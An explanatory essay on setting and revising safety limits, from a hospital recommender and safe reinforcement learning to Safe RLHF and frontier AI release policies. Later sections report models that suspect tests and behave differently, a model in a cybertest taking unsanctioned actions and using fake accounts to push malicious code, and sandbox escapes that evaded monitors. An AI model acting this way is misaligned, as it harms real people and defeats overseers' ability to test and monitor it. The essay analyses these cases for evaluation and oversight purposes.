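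The hospital can measure how many patients bleed, but this doesn't determine how many bleeds are acceptable. It could ask a doctor after each case what rate would be tolerable, and average the answers. Averaging would remove random disagreement but not a shared bias. If the right limit were 1% and doctors tended to say 1.5%, ten thousand answers would lead SPOT to estimate 1.5% with very little uncertainty. The doctors' answers might also drift towards whatever rate they had become used to, so the limit would gradually loosen if the recommender caused more bleeds.

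### Adjusting internal limits under a fixed total

Other methods keep the overall limit fixed and adjust how the system enforces it. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a robot avoids actions whose predicted future violations exceed an internal limit. After each episode, the algorithm compares the actual violations with the overall limit. It lowers the internal limit if they were above the overall limit and raises it if they were below.

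Adjusting the internal limit based on observed outcomes corrects for bad predictions. If the hospital's software predicted only half the true risk, an internal limit of 1% would let through doses with a 2% risk. The bleeding rate would exceed the budget, and the algorithm would lower the internal limit until the rate fell back within the budget. This process would not correct a budget that was itself wrong.

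Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts a total budget into a limit for each state the system reaches:

limit now = (budget left / steps left) × g.

The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks in heavy or rapidly changing traffic. If the policy proposes an action whose cost is above this limit, the software replaces it with a safer one. On four simulated driving tasks, this cut the average collision rate to 0.7%, from 8.2% for the same policy without protection. That comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adjusting the limit.

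The formula can also loosen the limit. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per step. If the car has spent 8 after 50 steps, the limit falls to 0.04, but if it has spent only 2, the limit rises to 0.16. A car that reaches its last step with 5 unspent may spend all 5 on that step, unless g reduces the limit. An engineer could prevent this by capping the limit at its starting value.

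The method needs accurate costs, known before each action, and a safe enough alternative in every state. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, explain that subtracting costs from a budget enforces the limit when outcomes are certain, but not when they are random. For random outcomes, they track a different quantity. In the hospital, a dose may or may not cause a bleed, and the system can subtract the bleed's cost from the budget only after the patient has suffered it.

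### Evidence for tightening and for loosening

If the recommender breaks its limit, the hospital has a reason to change the recommender, but not necessarily the limit. The case for tightening the limit is stronger when the harm it allows turns out to be worse than expected. Suppose 5% of major bleeds were fatal under the doctors, but 8 of the recommender's first 40 are. At the old rate, 8 or more deaths would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. If the fatality rate is now 20%, a limit of 1% allows four times as many deaths as the hospital intended. To restore the intended number, the hospital would need a limit of 0.25%, which is below the assumed floor of 0.5%. Tightening alone would therefore not be enough, and the hospital would have to withdraw the recommender or find a way to make bleeds less deadly.

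Good performance can also justify a tighter limit. If the recommender keeps bleeds at 0.6% without causing more clots than expected, the hospital can lower its limit from 1% to 0.7% so that a later version can't let bleeds rise back to 1%.

To justify loosening the limit, the hospital should show that it causes more harm than it prevents. A failed attempt to meet the limit doesn't show this, since another training method might succeed. A long record without accidents doesn't show it either, because a recommender that has always worked under a 1% limit has rarely given the doses that a 1.5% limit would allow, so its records contain little data on them.

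Testing a new limit directly takes many patients. According to the trade-off table, loosening the limit from 1% to 1.5% would reduce clots from 3.6% to 3.3%. A randomised trial would need about 46,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The group with the looser limit would have about 230 more bleeds and 138 fewer clots, which is worthwhile only if a clot is at least 1.7 times as bad as a bleed. Most hospitals could never run this trial, so they would have to rely on judgement and data from elsewhere.

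A simple calculation shows why the two directions can require different amounts of evidence. A change is worth making if the probability that it is right exceeds

loss if wrong / (loss if wrong + gain if right).

If wrongly loosening a limit would do ten times as much harm as correctly loosening it would do good, the hospital should be at least 91% sure that loosening is right before it acts. If wrongly tightening the limit would do only a tenth of the harm that correctly tightening it would prevent, the hospital needs to be only 9% sure that tightening is right.

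Those ratios are reasonable when mistakenly tightening a limit only slows a warehouse for a month, but mistakenly loosening it injures someone. Loosening should also require a stronger justification because the people who ask for it usually benefit from the extra reward, and the people at risk may not be involved in the decision.

The argument is weaker for the hospital's limit on bleeds, since a tighter limit means more clots. It could still make sense to tighten the limit urgently, but the hospital should review the change within weeks and count clots as carefully as bleeds. Otherwise the temporary limit could become permanent and keep causing clots, which no limit covers.

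### Who approves a change

US rules for medical devices offer a model. Since 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. This suits AI products, which developers may want to retrain every few months.

Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices, a manufacturer should describe its planned changes, explain how it will make and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The test procedure includes acceptance criteria, which work much like a safety limit. If a new version fails them, the manufacturer should not release it. A change that goes beyond the plan generally needs a new application.

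The most useful part of this arrangement is that the regulator sees the criteria before anyone knows the results, so a manufacturer can't quietly relax them after a disappointing test. However, a regulator that accepts vague criteria has approved almost any change in advance.

The hospital could write a similar plan for its recommender. The plan would allow retraining only if the upper confidence bound on the rate of bleeds among new patients stays at or below 1%. The software could adjust its internal limits within a stated range, and any doctor could stop the recommender immediately. The plan would not cover raising the 1% limit itself. That decision would go to a committee that includes patients and whose members don't depend on the recommender's success.

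### How revision can empty a limit

A series of small exceptions can undo a limit. In 1985, hot gas burned through a seal in one of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager who imposed it then waived it for flight after flight while the agency struggled to keep up with a crowded schedule. In January 1986, a seal on *Challenger* failed and seven people died. A presidential commission found that the waivers appeared to have come at the expense of safety, and that no system had required all levels of management to consider them.

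A company selling a learning system has similar reasons to make exceptions. Suppose the recommender's limit starts at 1%, and the recommender narrowly exceeds it every quarter. Each time, the hospital raises the limit by a tenth of its current value to allow the release. Each increase looks minor, but after two years the limit is 2.1%, slightly worse than the doctors' record before the project began. A rule that lets each version be up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the last has the same effect, since ten versions can take the rate from 2% to 3%.

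Automatic relaxation makes such drift harder to notice. A team that can't raise the limit openly could instead lower β, the penalty for relaxing it. In the hospital's example, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.005 more than doubled the final limit, although the official request stayed at 0.4%. Anyone who reviews changes to the limit therefore also needs to review changes to β and to the definition of the cost.

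The hospital can slow this process by comparing every proposed limit with the original one rather than the latest, and by setting a ceiling that no revision may exceed. It can also give each loosened limit an expiry date, after which the old limit returns unless someone presents new evidence. These rules work only if someone is willing to delay a release. If the recommender has missed its limit eight times and every release still went ahead on schedule, the limit has had no effect on what patients receive.

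## How are limits set for language models and AI agents?

Developers of language models set limits at two points. During training, they can put a numerical cap on how harmful the model's answers are on average, though what the number means depends on how people labelled the training data. Before release, they can require the finished model to meet certain criteria, which are mostly matters of judgement.

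### What a cost of zero means

A language model's answers have no obvious unit of harm like the hospital's bleeds. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used people's judgements to measure harm instead. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two answers to the same question. They also labelled each answer safe or harmful, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. The researchers then trained a "cost model" on these judgements to score how harmful an answer was.

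The comparisons alone can't determine where zero falls on this scale, because they determine only the difference between two scores. Since people only compared answers to the same question, the model could add 10 to the score of every answer to one question, subtract 5 from the score of every answer to another, and fit the data just as well. A limit of zero on the average score would therefore be arbitrary. Developers often penalise large scores to make training more stable, but this would only pull the scores towards an average of zero. Zero would then mean "about as harmful as a typical answer in the training data", which might be very harmful.

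The safety labels solve this problem. Dai and colleagues add a second training term, which pushes the scores towards

P(people label the answer harmful) = σ(cost).

Here σ is the S-shaped function from before, so if an answer has a cost of zero, people are equally likely to call it harmful or safe. A cost of −3 means roughly a 5% chance of a "harmful" label. These percentages are approximate because the comparisons also affect the scores. The high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues omits the label term but still uses zero as a limit.

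Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a harm score of at most zero. Training can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead. They trained a model in three rounds, with limits of 0, −3 and −3. The paper lists these limits among technical settings such as learning rates. The share of answers to their test questions that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

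This is a large improvement, but the cost model could not have measured it reliably. In the third round, it misclassified about 14% of its test answers, nearly six times the share of answers that were still harmful. To tell whether the final rate is 2% or 4%, a developer still needs people to read the answers.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to comparisons because one answer must get a higher cost even when both are harmless. In its example, the Safe RLHF cost model scored a safe answer about a jailbreak scene in a book at 0.80, and so classed it as unsafe. Its method instead uses a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe. But Dai and colleagues had tried using a classifier's scores as the cost, and found that training reduced harm much less. Comparisons seem useful for training a model to favor the better of two answers, even if they are a poor way to set the limit.

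### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

When costs can't be negative, a limit on the average cost also limits how often large costs occur. Learned costs can be negative, so limiting their average doesn't guarantee this. If 60% of answers have a cost of 5 and the other 40% have a cost of −10, the average is −1, and the model meets a limit of zero although most of its answers are harmful.

Liu, Zheng and Sun came close to this in practice in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They trained models with different fixed weights on cost and scored five answers to each of 2,000 questions. The last column below shows the estimated share of answers with a cost above zero, assuming the costs follow a bell curve with the reported spread.

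| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread | Estimated share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |
| Liu and colleagues, weight of 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| Liu and colleagues, weight of 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues prefer the last model because it earns the most reward while keeping the average cost below the limit of zero. Their choice is right by that standard, but nearly half of the model's answers may be on the harmful side of that limit.

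A simple remedy is to count each harmful answer as 1 and every other answer as 0, as the hospital does with bleeds, and limit the share of harmful answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) at least shows the difference by plotting the average cost during training alongside the number of answers in each batch of 128 with a cost above zero.

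### Models that suspect a test

A model that meets its training limit still has to pass tests before release. The results are a good guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there as in tests, and current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

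A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. But tests can't establish this if the model almost always suspects a test. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 1% on the rate of rule violations and runs 1,000 test tasks. The model suspects a test in 960 of them and breaks no rules in those. In the other 40, it breaks a rule 5% of the time. The developer should expect two violations, a rate of 0.2%, which is within the limit. If the model suspects a test in only a tenth of its real work, its violation rate there will be 4.5%.

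Even if the model broke no rule in any of the 1,000 tasks, the 40 in which it didn't suspect a test would support an upper limit of only about 7% on how often it breaks rules. The hospital had the same coverage problem when only ten of its 10,000 records matched the recommender. The developer could improve this evidence slowly with more tests of the same kind, or faster with more realistic ones.

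Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to try to measure whether the model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the choices changed. This is a serious gap, because an engineer needs to know the direction and size of the effect to correct a test result.

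A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In a 2026 cybersecurity test, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

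Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. That seems right, since a model that misjudges whether its targets are real in a test can make the same mistake in use.

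Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of the test. The answer matters for a release decision because only improved training would give a reason to expect better behaviour from the models in use.

### Can monitoring replace the tests?

A developer who doesn't trust the tests can monitor the model as it runs and stop it when it does something dangerous. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use as well as testing them. Monitoring limits harm only if it detects the dangerous behavior.

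AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

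The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If we include them, undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of runs. The 16% is the better guide if the model would refuse just as often in real use, but the 45% is more relevant if it refused because it suspected a test. AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards, so neither figure estimates the rate among ordinary users.

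### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in a test

A model can pass a test and still cause harm in use, even if it behaves identically in both, because so many people use it. A test of 1,000 queries with no harmful answers supports an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of harmful answers. At a billion queries a day, that limit would allow 3 million harmful answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each query. Instead of recording whether one answer was harmful, they measure the probability p that the query produces a harmful answer. They can do this by sampling many answers, or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text. A query whose first 50 answers are all harmless may still have a p of 1%. The forecast then takes four steps:

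1. Measure p for each of a few hundred test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. It holds for many distributions, but not all, when n is large enough.

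Suppose the line passes through two points. One query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. On this line, −ln p shrinks by a third whenever the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Queries | Forecast p for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 12.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 25.6% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries at the top. If the second point were 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 12.9% to 4.4%.

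Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from up to 500,000. The table shows average errors as factors, so 10 means that a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

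| Forecast | Error | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous query | 50 | 250 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |
| Share of queries that often produce harm, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |

An average error of 50 is less serious than it sounds because most of the probabilities were tiny, and the forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, that share rose to 86%. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This may be its biggest advantage, since underestimates are the more dangerous error here.

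They also asked a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many different standing instructions. When no instruction in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast of that choice's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. The questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

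A forecast like this is most useful for setting a limit when the predicted rate is far below the limit. If the limit is one harmful query in a million and the forecast is one in 2 million, an error of a factor of 6 could easily put the true rate over the limit. A forecast of one in 100 million would be more reassuring.

The forecasts were tested over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. People who want harmful answers change their questions when the first ones fail, so their queries may be more dangerous than a straight-line forecast would predict. The assumption also fails if the model suspects it is being tested.

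### How three developers decide on a release

None of these measurements determines by itself whether a company releases a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for making that decision.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, resembled a fixed limit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pausing if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with a policy that relies more on published risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new policy's basic principle as flexibility and argues that the change broke promises people had relied on.

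Flexibility is useful when a threshold turns out to be badly designed, but it also allows gradual loosening, as happened with the space shuttle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Some of the recent changes revised thresholds. A revision can make a threshold stricter or clearer, so the number of versions doesn't prove that the policy has weakened, and finding out requires comparing the latest version with the first.

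The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One sign of its highest level of AI self-improvement is progress at five times the speed of 2024, sustained for several months. These figures set thresholds for harms and capabilities. They don't cap the probability of harm, and OpenAI didn't derive them from an accident rate, as aviation regulators did with theirs. The company's leaders judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, with advice from an internal group.

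The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its critical capability levels mainly in words. When a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A governance body then decides whether the argument is good enough.

So the companies use numbers mostly to describe capabilities or harms, and words to describe how much risk they will accept. Even a capability threshold can leave room for argument, and it is of little use as an early warning if people still disagree months later about whether a model has crossed it. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already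 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What "low" risk rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The previous rating was "very low". One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe harmful tendencies that affect their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support the claim:

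- Experience with earlier models makes this unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately harmful training make it somewhat unlikely.
- The way Anthropic trained these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The results of alignment tests make it unlikely.

How strongly these four arguments support "very unlikely" depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30% (both figures are invented), and that a hidden problem exists only if all four arguments mislead. If they fail independently, the chance of a hidden problem is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 1 in 1,100. If they fail together, it could be as high as 10%. Awareness of tests is one possible shared cause of failure, as fog was for the camera and the radar, because the good record of earlier models also comes partly from tests.

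METR also reviewed this part of the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess is that the "low" rating is right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

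This is much weaker support than agreement on the rating suggests. A conclusion that a model is safe because it can't do much damage stops applying when a more capable model arrives, while one based on working safeguards might hold for longer. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

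Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, which makes the review a weaker outside check. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

### When a model fails its tests

A company that rejects one model will usually train another and test that. Each attempt adds to the chance of a wrong approval, as the hospital's monthly tests do. The danger grows if developers train the next model to fix the behaviours the tests caught. The new model may be better, or it may have learned to recognise and pass those tests. Tests that nobody used during development can help tell which has happened.

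### Should developers set a limit on probability?

A developer could instead adopt a limit like those for industrial sites, such as a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 per year that its model causes a catastrophe. To check it, the developer might multiply three estimates, all invented here:

5% (the model attempts something catastrophic) × 10% (the monitors miss it) × 1% (the attempt succeeds) = 1 in 20,000.

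Doing this lets everyone see what the conclusion depends on. If someone shows that the monitors would miss 45% of attempts instead of 10%, the risk rises to about 1 in 4,400, and the model no longer meets the limit. A rating of "low" could stay the same after that discovery. Risks stated as probabilities can also be added up. If ten companies each accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the public faces a total risk of up to 1 in 1,000 per year, which no single company chose. A company that states a limit also has to explain why the benefits of its model justify that figure rather than one ten times smaller.

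The argument against this approach is that nobody can measure most of these numbers. Aircraft limits rest on decades of accident data, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. If each of the three estimates is half its true value, the real risk is eight times the calculated risk, or 1 in 2,500. The developer's whole argument may also be wrong. If there is a 1% chance of that, and the risk would then be 5%, this adds another 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit. A company that wants to release its model can easily find reasons to lower one of the estimates, and the result will look more scientific than a rating of "low" without being better supported.

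Estimates also tend to assume that safeguards are switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors may be less likely than the public to misuse a model, but an estimate that relied on the filters would not have applied to those chats.

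I find the objections convincing against using such a number alone to approve a release, but less so against calculating it.

The developer can work backwards from the limit to find what each safeguard must achieve. If the other two estimates stay at 5% and 1%, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows the monitors to miss at most 20% of attempts. Engineers can test that requirement. If the monitors caught all 14 of 14 varied attempts, and those attempts resembled real ones, the result would support the requirement with 95% confidence. No comparable test exists for the other two estimates, so a person still has to decide whether to trust them, and should have to defend that decision to someone outside the company.
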